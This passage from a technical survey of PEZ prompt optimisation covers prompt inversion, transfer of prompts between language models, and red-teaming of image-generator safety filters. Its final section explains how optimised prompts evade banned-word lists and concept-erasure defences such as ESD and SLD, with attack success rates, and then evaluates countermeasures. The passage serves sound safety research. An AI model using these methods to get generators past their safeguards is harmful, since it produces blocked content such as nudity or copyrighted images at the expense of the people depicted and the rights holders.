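The comparison also included two methods that do not search over tokens. BLIP-2, an ordinary captioning model, describes a picture in one pass. PRISM uses a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) to propose prompts and revise them over several rounds based on the pictures they produce.

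The test started from 100 prompts that people had written for Stable Diffusion. Williams and colleagues generated ten pictures from each prompt, used every method to recover a prompt from each picture, and generated two new pictures from each recovered prompt. This design suits the task better than comparing two single pictures, because a generator produces a different picture each time it receives the same prompt.

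Their main measures of image similarity were the Fréchet inception distance (FID) and the kernel inception distance (KID), which compare the features of two sets of pictures. Lower is better for both. Small sets inflate the FID, so even a fresh set of pictures from the original prompts had an FID of 209.8. The KID for that set was close to zero, as it should be.

PRISM came first with an FID of 262.0 and a KID of 0.0385. The captioner BLIP-2 (270.1 and 0.0489) and PEZ (280.4 and 0.0482) scored about the same. GCG, random search and AutoDAN without the language prior did worse, while AutoDAN with the prior came close to BLIP-2. PEZ was the best of the methods that search freely over tokens, and it also ran much faster than the others.

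The ranking by CLIP loss was quite different. GCG and AutoDAN with the prior reached the highest similarity between prompt and picture, and PEZ was a close third. GCG's lower loss did not give it better pictures than PEZ. Every optimiser scored higher than PRISM, BLIP-2 and the prompts that had produced the pictures, so a search guided only by CLIP would reject the original prompt in favour of a string with a higher score.

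Reducing the loss still helps up to a point. During a PEZ run, the generated pictures became steadily more similar to the originals. GCG and random search found prompts about as good as their final ones within the first 25 of 3,000 steps. The two methods performed almost identically, which suggests that GCG's gradient shortlist contributed little on this task.

Williams and colleagues suspect that PEZ does better because its tokens stay closer to the picture's subject. For a picture of a goblin covered in moss, the PEZ prompt included "goofy", "smiling", "scary", "tree" and "orc". The GCG prompt included "greener", "trees" and "criticalrole", the name of a web series about the game Dungeons & Dragons. They suggest that PEZ's optimiser, which gradually shrinks the soft prompt, may make the prompt less likely to depend on one powerful keyword. They did not test this by switching the shrinkage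 off, and the example is a single picture.

Williams and colleagues also used a model to measure how similar the recovered prompts were in meaning to the originals. PRISM scored 0.440, BLIP-2 0.397, AutoDAN with the prior 0.355 and PEZ 0.346. They recommend a captioner for someone who just wants a usable prompt, because it is faster and writes ordinary sentences. They consider discrete search more useful for studying which tokens a generator responds to, and they note that GCG performed poorly here despite its success against chat models.

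### Newer methods with PEZ as a baseline

Most later methods try to make the prompts readable. VGD uses a language model for this. EDITOR starts from a caption, optimises the text encoder's output as a continuous vector, and uses a second trained model to turn that vector back into a sentence. *PromptEvolver* (Buchnick, Shamsian and colleagues, 2026) has a vision-language model write ten prompts and then combine and edit the best ones over several generations. Dualin, by Liu and colleagues, recovers both a prompt and the random noise the generator would need to redraw the picture.

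All four papers report image similarity on MS COCO for PEZ and for their own method:

| Study that introduced | PEZ | PH2P | VGD | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGD (2025) | 0.687 | 0.589 | 0.650 | 0.718 (VGD with an image-reading language model) |
| EDITOR (2025) | 0.745 | 0.789 | 0.725 | 0.796 |
| PromptEvolver (2026) | 0.73 | – | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| Dualin (2026) | 0.725 | 0.791 | 0.804 | 0.906 |

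Scores are not comparable between rows because the studies used different generators and scoring models. Within each row the new method scores best, but the order of the older methods varies. PEZ beats PH2P by almost 0.1 in the first study and loses to it in two others. It is ahead of VGD in two studies, level with it in one and behind it in one.

Kim and colleagues state that VGD with the image-reading model LLaVA-1.5 has the best similarity scores on all four of their datasets, but in their own results for Celeb-A, PEZ scored 0.622 and the best version of VGD scored 0.546. Without LLaVA-1.5, VGD scored below PEZ in nine of the twelve comparisons at equal length. PEZ may do well on celebrity portraits because it can use fragments of names, which a general description of a face would not contain.

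The choice of CLIP model is one likely reason the order changes. VGD's score on Lexica.art fell from 0.735 to 0.655 and 0.626 when Kim and colleagues ran it with two CLIP models that did not match the generator's text encoder. PEZ depends on the same match, and the EDITOR and Dualin studies used Stable Diffusion 1.5, which has a different text encoder from version 2.

Liu and colleagues report a similarity of only 0.209 between PEZ's prompts and the target pictures on MS COCO, even though PEZ maximises this similarity. That was the lowest score of all the methods, including a plain BLIP caption at 0.264. PEZ scored about 0.40 to 0.48 in the original paper's length test, and every optimiser scored higher than the captioner in the comparison by Williams and colleagues. The most natural explanation is that Liu and colleagues optimised the PEZ prompts on one CLIP model and scored them with another,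 in which case their figures may understate what PEZ can do on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

Better models account for much of the progress since 2023. Buchnick and colleagues included a simple baseline that asks a recent vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, for 60 prompts and keeps the one whose pictures score best. On LAION it scored 0.79, compared with 0.63 for PEZ and 0.66 for CLIP Interrogator. On Celeb-A it only tied with PEZ at 0.64. The baseline also used a newer generator, FLUX.2-klein, while the older methods kept the ones they were designed for, so the scores reflect the generators as well as the prompts. Buchnick and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out a direct comparison of image quality. In their test, human judges preferred PromptEvolver's picture to the baseline's in 521 of 956 comparisons, or 54%.

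The gap in readability is much clearer. In Li and colleagues' tests of EDITOR, PEZ prompts had a perplexity of about 8,000 to 11,000, depending on the dataset, compared with 540 to 700 for VGD and 80 to 190 for EDITOR. Liu and colleagues had two AI models rate how well each prompt described its picture, apparently out of 10. PEZ scored 3.8 with GPT-4o and 3.5 with Gemini 3.0, while VGD scored 8.6 and 8.1.

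Starting PEZ from a caption instead of random tokens makes its prompts less strange. Li and colleagues tried this on part of Flickr30k, a set of everyday photographs. Perplexity fell from about 15,700 to 3,000, and the prompts became more similar in meaning to the reference captions, while image similarity barely changed (0.714 and 0.713). They describe the benefit as slight, but a user who wants to edit the prompt afterwards gets a more readable text.

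Li and colleagues attribute the weakness of PEZ and PH2P to projection. They measured an average cosine similarity of only 0.167 between an optimised vector and its nearest token embedding, and conclude that projection moves the search far from a good solution. This conclusion does not follow for PEZ, because PEZ never uses the optimised vectors themselves as a prompt.

Dualin's large lead in the table comes mostly from the noise. On pictures from DiffusionDB, a collection of user prompts, Dualin scored 0.928 with the recovered prompt and noise together, and 0.807 with the prompt alone, almost the same as VGD's 0.806. With the recovered noise and an empty or random prompt, it scored 0.739, higher than the 0.720 for PEZ's prompts with ordinary random noise. The noise preserves much of the original picture's layout, which a short text can hardly describe. It is also specific to the generator,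 and a user cannot type it into a text box.

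## Classification prompts moved from a small language model to larger ones

Wen and colleagues used text classification to test whether prompts transfer between language models. They optimised prompts on GPT-2 Large and then tried them on models with up to nine times as many parameters. If the prompts still work on the larger models, a user can run the search on a small model, where gradients take less compute, and use the result on a model that is too large to search or that accepts only text.

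### A language model as a classifier

A language model predicts the next token, so an experimenter who wants it to classify a text has to turn the question into a missing word. This takes a template, which is a fixed phrase with a gap, and one label word per class. SST-2 is a collection of sentences from film reviews, each marked as positive or negative. For this task the template was "It was" followed by a gap, and the label words were "positive" and "negative". With an invented review, the input looks like this:

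[10 prompt tokens] a warm and funny film. It was ___

The prediction is the label word that the model considers more probable in the gap:

prediction = the y in {positive, negative} with the highest p(y | P, x, template)

where P is the prompt and x is the review. If the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.02 and "negative" 0.01, the prediction is positive, even though other words share the remaining 97%.

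A prompt can raise accuracy by helping the model detect the reviewer's opinion, or by shifting the model's output toward one of the two label words on every review. The shift helps if the model is biased toward the other word regardless of the review's content.

PEZ searched for the 10 tokens placed before the review, using the negative log-probability of the correct label word as the task loss, with or without the fluency term. One of the resulting SST-2 prompts contained vocabulary that suits film reviews: "negative", "immature", "energetic" and "screenplay", along with fragments of "Hollywood".

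### Results on film reviews

For each method, Wen and colleagues ran the search for 5,000 steps and kept the five prompts with the highest validation accuracy. They then tested these prompts, without further search, on four larger models: GPT-2 XL, T5-LM-XL (a 3-billion-parameter version of Google's T5) and two sizes of OPT, a family of open models from Meta. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, with standard errors.

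| Method | GPT-2 Large (source) | GPT-2 XL | T5-LM-XL | OPT-2.7B | OPT-6.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template only | 80.84 | 73.85 | 52.75 | 72.48 | 58.72 |
| AutoPrompt-SGD | 87.56 ± 0.35 | 78.19 ± 2.68 | 56.01 ± 1.67 | 73.69 ± 1.63 | 65.28 ± 1.75 |
| FluentPrompt | 88.33 ± 0.35 | 78.53 ± 2.82 | 55.64 ± 0.59 | 70.39 ± 2.08 | 61.74 ± 1.25 |
| PEZ without fluency term | 88.12 ± 0.15 | 77.80 ± 3.45 | 61.12 ± 2.94 | 76.93 ± 1.29 | 71.72 ± 3.16 |
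| PEZ with fluency term | 88.05 ± 0.55 | 79.72 ± 3.26 | 63.30 ± 2.30 | 77.18 ± 3.82 | 72.39 ± 1.82 |

How well PEZ's prompts transferred depends on the measure used. With the fluency term, accuracy fell from 88.05% on GPT-2 Large to 72.39% on OPT-6.7B. *DP-OPT* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) treats this 15.7-point drop as a significant loss from transfer. But accuracy with the template alone fell by 22.1 points between the same models. The prompt therefore added 7.2 points to the template's accuracy on GPT-2 Large and 13.7 points on OPT-6.7B, so by this measure it helped more on the new model.

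The gain over the template suggests that the prompt does something useful on a model it was not optimised for. But a user who just wants the most accurate classifier would do better to stay with GPT-2 Large, which beat all four larger models when each used the same prompts. Wen and colleagues note that a larger model is not automatically more accurate in this setting.

They also conclude that all the gradient-based methods transfer when compared with the template alone. The one exception in their results is FluentPrompt on OPT-2.7B, which scored 70.39%, about two points below the template.

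The soft prompt scored 93.35% on GPT-2 Large, but its vectors have the wrong length for the other models. Even with vectors of the right length, it would probably have transferred poorly. *Zero-Shot Continuous Prompt Transfer* (2023) tested soft prompts copied between BERT-large and RoBERTa-large, two older models that both use vectors of 1,024 numbers. Accuracy on a test of factual knowledge was 6.27% in one direction and 0.49% in the other. The paper also proposes a method for converting soft prompts from one model to another.

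### Which differences exceed the noise

The preprint and the conference version of the PEZ paper report the same averages but different spreads. On OPT-6.7B, the spread for PEZ with the fluency term is 1.82 in the preprint, which gives standard errors, and 4.07 in the conference version, where Wen and colleagues give standard deviations. The standard deviation describes how much the five prompts differ from one another. The standard error describes the uncertainty of their average, and the two figures agree:

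standard error = standard deviation / √n = 4.07 / √5 ≈ 1.82

PEZ leads AutoPrompt-SGD by 7.11 percentage points on OPT-6.7B. Combining the two methods' standard errors gives a standard error of √(1.82² + 1.75²) ≈ 2.53 for this difference, so the lead is about 2.8 standard errors. The next table repeats this calculation for all four target models. Each cell shows how far PEZ with the fluency term leads, first in percentage points and then in standard errors.

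| PEZ with fluency term compared with | GPT-2 XL | T5-LM-XL | OPT-2.7B | OPT-6.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template only | 5.9 (1.8) | 10.6 (4.6) | 4.7 (1.2) | 13.7 (7.5) |
| AutoPrompt-SGD | 1.5 (0.4) | 7.3 (2.6) | 3.5 (0.8) | 7.1 (2.8) |
| FluentPrompt | 1.2 (0.3) | 7.7 (3.2) | 6.8 (1.6) | 10.7 (4.8) |
| PEZ without fluency term | 1.9 (0.4) | 2.2 (0.6) | 0.3 (0.1) | 0.7 (0.2) |

With only five prompts per method, a lead over another method must be about 2.3 standard errors to pass the usual 5% test, and a lead over the template must be about 2.8. PEZ clears these thresholds on T5-LM-XL and OPT-6.7B but not on GPT-2 XL or OPT-2.7B. Even its leads of 2.6 and 2.8 standard errors over AutoPrompt-SGD would fail a test that corrects for making four comparisons, which are more likely than a single comparison to produce a passing result by chance.

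The results on SST-2 do not support the claim that the fluency term improves transfer. Its largest effect is 2.2 points, and on OPT-6.7B the gain of 0.67 points is about a fifth of a standard error. Average scores were higher with the term on all four models, but the same five prompts produced all four averages, so one lucky set could account for every lead.

The spreads for GPT-2 Large are less clear. The conference version's figures are only about 1.4 times those in the preprint, but with five prompts they should be 2.2 times as large. This matters little because all the hard-prompt methods scored within 0.8 points of each other on the source model.

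### The effect of choosing the best prompts

Keeping the five best prompts makes the test less informative about an ordinary run of PEZ. The averages measure how well selected prompts transfer, and the standard errors cover only the variation among them. Someone who runs the search once should expect a lower score on the source model, and possibly on the others too.

Selecting the highest-scoring prompt can also inflate the score on the source model. If many prompts are about equally good, the one that scores highest on a given set of examples does so partly because it happens to suit those examples. This advantage does not fully carry over to another model, so some of the apparent loss from transfer may come from the inflated source score.

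A more recent experiment with soft prompts gives an idea of how large this inflation can be. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* chose settings for the image model Gemma-4-12B using examples held out from training sets with only ten examples per class. Across eight datasets, the chosen settings beat the control by an average of 11.0 points on the held-out examples, but beat the unprompted model by only 0.8 points on the test data. On three of the eight, the apparent gain became a loss on the test data. The problem was much milder for PEZ's SST-2 prompts because the held-out set had 5,000 examples.

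A prompt's accuracy on the source model is also a poor guide to how well it transfers. The five PEZ prompts with the fluency term had nearly the same accuracy on GPT-2 Large, but on OPT-2.7B they averaged 77.18% with a standard deviation of 8.54 points. Given that spread, either at least one prompt scored below the template's 72.48% or one reached about 92%. A user would therefore need labelled examples to test several prompts on the target model before relying on one.

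### News articles and very small training sets

The AGNEWS task is to identify the topic of a news article. The template was "It was about", and the label words were "politics", "sports", "business" and "technology". Wen and colleagues found a clearer advantage for PEZ here than on film reviews. On GPT-2 Large, its 10-token prompts reached 77.06% without the fluency term and 76.94% with it, compared with 74.62% for FluentPrompt and 74.36% for AutoPrompt-SGD. This lead of about two points is many times the standard error. On a third dataset, Amazon product reviews, all the hard-prompt methods scored between 87.4% and 87.8%.

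The soft prompt reached 92.76% on AGNEWS, nearly 16 points above PEZ. On SST-2 the gap was about five points, so the accuracy lost by using real tokens varies a lot between tasks.

When Wen and colleagues moved the AGNEWS prompts to GPT-2 XL, PEZ had the highest accuracy of the search methods with the fluency term (67.59%) and the lowest without it (59.45%). The template alone scored 52.42%. The eight-point difference is the best evidence that fluency helps transfer, but its strength is uncertain because the spreads are labeled inconsistently. The same GPT-2 Large figures appear as standard errors in one table and as standard deviations in another. If the GPT-2 XL spreads are standard deviations, the difference is about 2.0 standard errors, again assuming five prompts. If they are already standard errors, it is about 0.9.

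In a separate experiment, they gave PEZ only two or four labelled articles per class (8 or 16 in total), plus an equal number of held-out articles. They searched for three tokens and placed them after the article instead of before it. Each run took about five minutes, and they repeated the search with 100 random seeds.

| Articles per class | Template only | Soft prompt | PEZ with fluency term | PEZ without fluency term |
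|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58.34 | 74.92 ± 0.58 | 70.93 ± 0.60 | 70.07 ± 0.81 |
| 4 | 58.34 | 79.93 ± 0.36 | 74.15 ± 0.48 | 73.99 ± 0.45 |

Three tokens learned from 16 articles came within about three points of the 10-token prompts learned from the full training set. Their position may partly explain this, since they were now close to the blank the model had to fill. The soft prompt's lead also shrank to between four and six points, perhaps because free vectors need more data before their extra flexibility helps.

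These averages include every seed, so they describe an ordinary run better than the SST-2 figures do. Multiplying the standard errors by √100 gives standard deviations of roughly 5 to 8 points for PEZ, so single runs differed considerably. The fluency term again made no measurable difference. Many of the best prompts were gibberish, but others were readable, including some that named a news source such as the BBC and some that presented the article as a blog post.

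### Later tests of transfer

Hong and colleagues repeated the SST-2 experiment with newer models. They optimised PEZ prompts on Vicuna-7b, an open chat model, and accuracy fell by 6.9 points when they moved the prompts to OpenAI's DaVinci-003. They then showed Vicuna-7b examples it had classified correctly and incorrectly, and had it write the instructions itself. On SST-2 these instructions scored 92.8% on Vicuna-7b and 92.7% on DaVinci-003. On three other tasks, accuracy rose by 5.6 to 15.3 points when they moved Vicuna-7b's instructions to DaVinci-003.

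The SST-2 comparison favours the written instructions, because both kinds of prompt were moved between the same two models. The rises on the other tasks are weaker evidence, since DaVinci-003 may be better at those tasks with any sensible instruction.

PEZ did much worse in image classification. CLIP and similar models can classify a picture without further training by comparing it with one sentence per class, such as "a photo of a pug", and choosing the closest. In *AdaBoosting Text Prompts for Vision-Language Models*, Jin, Sung and colleagues (2026) adapted PEZ to replace the words around the class name with 16 optimised tokens. They ran the search on a small CLIP model, RN50, with 16 labelled pictures per class, then used the prompts on the larger ViT-L/14. Their own method, Text Prompt Boosting (TPB), selects ready-made descriptions from a large pool and combines many classifiers built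 from them. The table shows average accuracy over eleven datasets.

| Model | Handwritten template | PEZ | TPB |
|---|---|---|---|
| RN50 (source) | 55.98 | 61.09 | 70.32 |
| ViT-L/14 (target) | 71.07 | 53.02 | 78.46 |

PEZ gained five points on the source model but ended up 18 points below the handwritten template on the target. The same prompts scored 12 to 28 points below the template on all nine other large models that Jin and colleagues tried. TPB's advantage of combining many prompts doesn't explain PEZ's failure. ProAPO, a rival method, searches over ordinary sentences and does not use boosting. With another CLIP model, ViT-B/32, as the source, it averaged 80.0% on five large models, compared with 76.8% for the template and 58.9% for PEZ.

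Jin and colleagues blame the prompts' lack of meaning. PEZ's prompt for pugs included "adorable" and "gorgeous", but also "violets" and several fragments, and they argue that such strings act as codes specific to one model. They did not test this by changing only the fluency of the prompts. Overfitting to a few pictures probably also contributed. With one labelled picture per class, PEZ scored 42.4% on RN50 itself, far below the template. For prompts from ViT-B/32, using sixteen pictures instead of one raised the average on the five large models from 49.1% to 58.9%, so part of what PEZ learned from the additional pictures carried over.

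Unreadable prompts can transfer between models in other settings. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) optimised 100 prompts on Vicuna to have the same effect as ordinary prompts. Most of the optimised prompts made no sense to human readers. GPT-4 judged whether each response answered the original prompt, and it gave more than half of the optimised prompts its top rating on every other model tested except Claude 3 Haiku. But the searches started from text written by GPT-4, so the optimised prompts may have kept meaningful words that a random start would not supply.

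Readable prompts also lose some of their benefit when used on a different model. In *No Loss, No Gain* (2025), instructions optimised for DeepSeek-V3 usually helped Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4.1 less than they helped DeepSeek-V3, and in a few cases did worse than the initial instructions. *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks* (2026) reports an average gain of 3.5 points when models used advice distilled from their own reasoning, and 1.3 points when the advice came from another model. On a difficult test of logical inference in *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), using a prompt optimised for another model lowered accuracy by 1.4% on average.

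Whether a transferred prompt will help or hurt can be hard to predict for a given pair of models. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) covers 49 transfers of prompts for solving chess puzzles, of which 31 helped, 16 hurt and two changed nothing. A prompt from a weaker model raised the accuracy of DeepSeek V4 Pro from 14.49% to 17.59%.

### What may help or block transfer

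Shared training data and a shared tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, seem likely to help prompts transfer between models. If the tokenisers differ, the target model may split an optimised prompt into tokens that PEZ never tested. This should affect ordinary words less than random fragments.

These factors do not explain the results above. PEZ's prompts added only 5.9 points on GPT-2 XL, which is the model most closely related to GPT-2 Large and uses the same tokeniser, but 10.6 points on T5-LM-XL, which uses a different one. PEZ's prompts also failed to transfer between RN50 and ViT-L/14, which share a tokeniser and a collection of training images.

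The strength of the baseline fits the pattern better. On SST-2, the prompts helped most on T5-LM-XL and OPT-6.7B, where the template alone scored below 60%, and least on the two models where it scored above 70%. A score near 50% on a two-way task often means the model gives the same answer to most inputs. Almost any text in front of the review might change that and raise accuracy, even if it carries no information about the task. In the image experiment, by contrast, PEZ's tokens replaced a handwritten sentence that already worked well on the larger models, so performance had more room to fall.

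Optimisation can also remove parts of a prompt that only the target model needs. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) shortened a prompt's worked examples as far as possible while the prompt still worked on one model, then tested the result on five others. The shortened prompts usually still worked, but one made for Qwen-2.5-32b failed on all five. PEZ's loss likewise measures only how well a prompt works on the source model, so the search doesn't favour a clear instruction over a fragment that happens to work.

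Wen and colleagues did not include a control that could separate these explanations for SST-2. Placing ten random tokens before each review would show how much of the gain comes from having any extra text, and using a short handwritten instruction instead would show how much a plain description of the task achieves on each model.

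## Testing the safety filters of image generators

An image service can check for unwanted content by comparing the prompt with a list of banned words, examining the features that a text encoder computes from the prompt, or inspecting the finished picture before the user sees it. A developer can also change the generator so that it no longer draws such content. Researchers have used PEZ, or its update rule, to test several of these protections.

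### Word lists and feature checks

In early 2023, Midjourney used a list of banned words to filter prompts. MIT Technology Review's *AI image generator Midjourney blocks porn by banning words* (2023) found that the service rejected prompts containing "placenta" and other words about human reproduction, but accepted "liver" and "kidney". Midjourney's founder called the ban temporary. That March, fake pictures of Donald Trump's arrest spread online, and the service also blocked the word "arrest", although it has many innocent uses.

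A word list blocks some harmless requests and also misses unwanted ones. It excludes only strings that contain a banned token, but the generator responds to the text encoder's features, which are similar for many different strings. If the list bans 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, about 98.4% of all eight-token strings contain none of them. Nearly all of those strings are useless for producing any particular picture, but a search needs to find only one with the right features.

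A feature check compares meanings instead of spellings. In its simplest form, it blocks a prompt P if

S(f(P), f(c)) > τ

where f is the text encoder, S is cosine similarity, c is the name of a banned concept and τ is a threshold. A synonym or a string of gibberish with the same features as the banned word then fails the check too. *Latent Guard* (2024) refines this idea by training an additional layer on top of the text encoder to detect banned concepts. The operator can add a concept to the list or remove one without retraining. The threshold still involves a trade-off, since a low value blocks harmless prompts on related subjects and a high value lets more unwanted prompts through.

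### The Midjourney demonstration

Midjourney had also banned a word to protect the copyright in *Afghan Girl*, a famous portrait photograph. Wen and colleagues used PEZ to find a prompt that avoided the word but had text features similar to those of the banned request, and Midjourney returned a picture much like the photograph. They then imagined that Midjourney banned a word from the new prompt, and later another, and they found a replacement each time. They conclude that lists of banned words cannot stop this kind of search, and suspect that only "complete feature-based content detectors" might.

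This is thin evidence about Midjourney because it covers one subject, and Wen and colleagues give neither a success rate nor the number of attempts. They also did not try describing the photograph by hand without the banned word, which might have worked just as well. The example therefore shows that the list of banned words was weak, but not that an attacker needed an optimiser to get past it.

Midjourney soon replaced its word filter with a system that interprets words in context, introduced with version 5.1, according to The Decoder's *Midjourney now has an easy mode and a new AI moderation system*. A quick scan checks each prompt, and users who disagree with its decision can request up to 25 reviews a day by a more powerful system. The argument against word lists follows from how text encoders work, so it does not depend on Midjourney.

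The word "complete" matters in Wen and colleagues' conclusion because a feature check can recognise a concept however the user words it, but only if the developer has included that concept. They cite *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (Rando, Paleka and colleagues, 2022), which reverse-engineered Stable Diffusion's filter. That filter compares the finished picture with a fixed set of concepts in CLIP's feature space. The paper found that the set covered sexual content but not violence or gore, so disturbing pictures of those kinds passed easily.

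### Using the image model in the search

Other developers tried to remove the content from the generator's output without blocking any prompts. Chin, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Prompting4Debugging*, tested three such mechanisms on versions of Stable Diffusion:

- ESD retrains part of the model so that it no longer draws a chosen concept.
- SLD leaves the weights alone and steers each denoising step away from unsafe concepts. They tested two strengths, SLD-MAX and SLD-STRONG.
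- A negative prompt also steers the model during generation, away from whatever the negative prompt names.

Their method, Prompting4Debugging (P4D), uses PEZ's update rule with a different loss. It starts from a prompt P that produces an unwanted picture on the unprotected model, and searches for a prompt P* that has the same effect on the protected one:

L(P*) = ‖ε(z, P, t) − ε′(z, P*, t)‖²

Here z is a noisy version of the unwanted picture at denoising step t, and ε and ε′ are the two models' estimates of the noise. If the estimates match, the protected model should remove the noise in the same way and produce a similar picture. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) points out that PEZ with its usual loss needs no access to the image model.

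Most of the tests concerned nudity. Chin and colleagues started with 854 prompts from a public collection and, for each safety mechanism, kept those that produced nudity on the unprotected model but not on the protected one. This left 361 prompts for ESD, 204 for SLD-MAX, 112 for SLD-STRONG and 209 for the negative prompt. The researchers generated three pictures from each new prompt and counted a failure if an automatic classifier flagged at least one. The original prompts had a failure rate of zero because of how they were selected.

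They ran P4D in two ways, optimising 16 new tokens or inserting an optimised token after every third token of the original prompt. For comparison, they repeated both with random tokens instead of optimised ones. They also ran PEZ twice, once with its usual CLIP loss on a picture from the unprotected model, and once with a loss computed through the protected model. The table shows the failure rates in per cent.

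| Method | ESD | SLD-MAX | SLD-STRONG | Negative prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 random tokens | 0.95 | 8.21 | 10.55 | 2.64 |
| Original prompt with random tokens inserted | 14.13 | 22.94 | 23.12 | 18.24 |
| PEZ with CLIP loss | 12.47 | 24.51 | 28.57 | 20.57 |
| PEZ through the protected model | 26.59 | 22.06 | 22.32 | 12.44 |
| P4D, 16 new tokens | 50.65 | 25.67 | 34.03 | 25.44 |
| P4D, tokens inserted | 47.19 | 38.69 | 37.84 | 20.36 |
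| P4D, either version | 66.58 | 52.66 | 55.29 | 40.98 |

PEZ with the CLIP loss did far better than a string of random tokens, so its prompts conveyed what was in the pictures. But it did about as well as inserting random tokens into the original prompt, which requires no search. The safety mechanisms are apparently sensitive to almost any change in wording, so a study that compared PEZ only with the direct request would overstate the optimiser's contribution.

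P4D uses the same update rule as PEZ, so its lead comes from the loss. With 16 new tokens, P4D leads by 38 points on ESD but by 1 to 5.5 points on the other three mechanisms. Access to the protected model improved PEZ's results on ESD and worsened them on the other three, so access alone was not enough. Chin and colleagues conclude that a search needs information from both models. The bottom row of the table exaggerates P4D's advantage because it combines two searches, while each PEZ row contains one.

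ESD has the highest failure rate under P4D, but it still stops the most prompts. Each mechanism was tested only on prompts it had already stopped, and ESD had stopped the most. If we apply the combined failure rates to the number of prompts, ESD still stops about 120 after the attack, SLD-MAX about 97 and SLD-STRONG about 50. These counts are a fairer comparison than the percentages because all three mechanisms start from the same 854 prompts and the same version of Stable Diffusion.

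Chin and colleagues suggest that ESD may only break the link between certain words and the content, so the model can still draw it. A test with harmless objects fits this explanation. After ESD removed French horns, P4D's 16-token prompts brought them back in 62.62% of cases, compared with 0.50% for random tokens.

Soft prompts did not have their usual advantage in these tests. With soft prompts of 16 free vectors, ESD's failure rate was 13.32%, about a quarter of its rate with 16 real tokens. Against the other safety mechanisms, soft prompts did about as well as P4D or worse. Perhaps free vectors can match the noise estimates at individual steps without producing the right picture, similar to the way long PEZ prompts overfit to CLIP.

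### How the search affects the measurement

A safety mechanism can also look stronger than it is because it hinders the search. Chin and colleagues switched off SLD's steering and the negative prompt while optimising the prompts, then switched them back on for testing. With 16-token prompts, this raised the failure rate from 25.67% to 40.98% for SLD-MAX and from 34.03% to 50.25% for SLD-STRONG, but only from 25.44% to 27.93% for the negative prompt. They compare this to a known problem with image classifiers, where some defences make gradients less useful without removing the underlying weakness.

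The rate also depends on the number of attempts. On ESD, prompts of 8, 16 and 32 tokens had failure rates of 54.85%, 50.65% and 59.00%, so no length was clearly best. ESD failed on 77.91% of the test prompts for at least one of the three lengths. A measured failure rate is therefore a lower bound on the rate a longer search could find.

The share of prompts that transferred from one safety mechanism to another varied widely. Of the 16-token prompts found on ESD, about 95% also worked on SLD-MAX, 97% on SLD-STRONG and 62% on the negative prompt, but fewer than 20% of the prompts found on either version of SLD worked on ESD. A developer who tests a mechanism only with prompts found on a weaker one could easily overestimate its strength.

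Chin and colleagues then tried prompts that had worked on all four protected models on services accessed in March 2024. The failure rate was 8.77% on DALL-E 3 and 30.70% on Midjourney, which had long since replaced its word list. It was 56.14% on SDXL, which they call closed although its weights are public. These prompts came from the version of P4D that inserts tokens into the original text. Without results for the original prompts on the same services, we cannot tell how much the inserted tokens contributed.

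### Defences and their measured effects

*Espresso* (Das, Duddu and colleagues, 2024) filters images after they are generated. It compares each image with an unwanted concept and an acceptable alternative, such as "violence" and "peaceful", and blocks the image if it is closer to the unwanted concept. Stable Diffusion's filter checks only the distance to the unwanted concept, so an attacker can move the image away from that concept in any direction.

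They also adapted PEZ to take defences into account by adding two terms to the loss, which favour prompts whose features are far from the name of the unwanted concept and close to the acceptable one. This is a more demanding test than PEZ with its original loss, which ignores defences. They assumed that the attacker has a full local copy of the generator and the filter, whereas a real customer can only submit prompts and see the results.

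To make Espresso more robust, Das and colleagues trained it to separate the unwanted and acceptable concepts more widely. They tested this with a stronger attack based on free vectors, using ten adversarial prompts per concept. The margin by which the pictures resembled the unwanted concept more than the acceptable one grew by 64% for nudity and 56% for violence, but by less than 1% for Captain Marvel. A feature filter can also block acceptable pictures, as a word list can. Espresso scored only 0.37 out of 1 for preserving acceptable pictures when the unwanted concept was "Nemo", the name of both a cartoon fish and a ship's captain. With the more precise "Nemo fish", it scored 0.97 on a smaller set of prompts.

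More recent measurements show large differences between methods that change the model. *M-ErasureBench* (2025) measured how often a supposedly erased concept reappeared under ordinary prompts and under adversarially optimised ones:

| Model | Ordinary prompts (%) | Adversarial prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion without erasure | 96.1 | 95.0 |
| ESD | 26.5 | 66.7 |
| UCE | 18.5 | 36.9 |
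| Receler | 15.0 | 14.8 |

UCE edits the layers that connect the text to the picture. Receler includes adversarial prompts in its training, which probably explains why the attack gained nothing against it. UCE and Receler look almost equally good with ordinary prompts, so a test without adversarial prompts would miss most of the difference between them.

Checks on a prompt's features have also kept attack success rates low in tests. *SafeGuider* (2025) examines the vector that the text encoder produces for the marker at the end of a prompt. Its developers tested it on Stable Diffusion 1.4 against attackers who knew both the model and the defence, and report an attack success rate of at most 1.84%. They found that optimising a prompt for harmful content tends to strengthen the harmful meaning in its features, which makes the prompt easier to detect. Attackers also couldn't get a usable prompt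 by replacing the end marker's vector with one from a harmless prompt, because no text corresponds to the altered vectors. These are the developers' own results on a model from 2022, and a different search method might succeed more often.

Prompts from P4D were still in use as a test in 2026. *DiSCO* (2026) presents a defence that itself optimises prompts, and tests it with prompts from P4D and three other attacks on two older versions of Stable Diffusion and on the newer Flux and Stable Diffusion 3. The evaluation uses NudeNet, a nudity detector, to decide which pictures need the defence and counts all the others as safe, so it overlooks any unsafe pictures that NudeNet misses. Reusing released prompts is also a weaker test than searching for new ones that get past the defence.

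Commercial services now combine several checks. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a language model that screens each request and a second model that checks the generator's text and image inputs and the finished picture. In OpenAI's test with deliberately difficult prompts, the two versions of Images 2.5 showed an unsafe picture 1.09% and 1.41% of the time, compared with 1.64% for Images 2.0. None of these differences was statistically significant. OpenAI notes that the results apply to a fixed set of prompts and that the automatic labels may contain errors.

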